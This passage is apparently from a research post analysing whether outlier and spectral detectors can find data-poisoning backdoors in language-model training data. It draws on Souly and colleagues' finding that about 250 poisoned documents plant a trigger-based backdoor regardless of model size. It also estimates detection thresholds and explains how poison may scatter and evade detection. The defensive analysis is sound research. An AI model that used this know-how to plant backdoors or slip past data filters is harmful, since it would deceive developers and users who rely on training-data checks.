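For a fixed number of poisons, the distance √s at which they become visible grows as the fourth root of n, so 16 times as much data doubles this distance.

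This matters because Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack. If attackers needed a fixed percentage of the data, b would grow faster than √n and the poison would become easier to see. The team trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting, and tested a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for both, and 100 were too few for either.

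The result also held for fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. According to the formula, a hundredfold increase in n makes the required distance about 3.2 times as large.

Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behavior they trigger as low-stakes, and more complex behavior might need more poison. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training.

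Suppose that each document has one representation with 4,096 dimensions, and that clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model is then trained on about 7 million documents and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 155 million. For 250 poisons to produce an outlier, they would have to be 26 clean standard deviations away in the smaller dataset and 56 in the larger one. Larger models usually have wider layers too, which would raise the figure for the larger model.

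The calculation assumes that the defender knows the clean covariance exactly, that the samples are independent and don't have very heavy tails, and that the poisons form one group with the same covariance as the clean data.

It also assumes that s stays the same as the dataset and model grow, which is the assumption I trust least.

The backdoors worked equally well at every size, which suggests that the models respond to the trigger about equally strongly. But s also depends on how much clean representations vary in that direction, which Souly and colleagues did not measure.

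The condition applies to detectors that look for a direction of excess variance, and other scores can do better on very large datasets. Squared length after whitening is computed for each sample separately, so it can work even when the poison is a negligible share of the data. If the clean data is Gaussian, a defender who accepts 250 false alarms could find nearly all the poison at a distance of about 24 standard deviations in the smaller dataset and 25 in the larger one. But real text is unlikely to be Gaussian. A set of 155 million documents probably includes far more than 250 harmless ones, such as tables, code fragments or corrupted files, that have very unusual representations and would fill the top of the ranking.

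Dividing the data into groups can also help if most of the poison lands in the same group. In image classification, the poisoned examples share a label, so grouping by label keeps them together. If a defender split the 155 million documents into 100 equal groups and all 250 poisoned documents fell into one of them, the distance needed for detection would drop from 56 to 18 standard deviations. If they were spread evenly over the groups, it would rise to nearly 180. In the pretraining attack, each poisoned document begins with text from a randomly chosen ordinary document, so sorting by topic could well scatter them.
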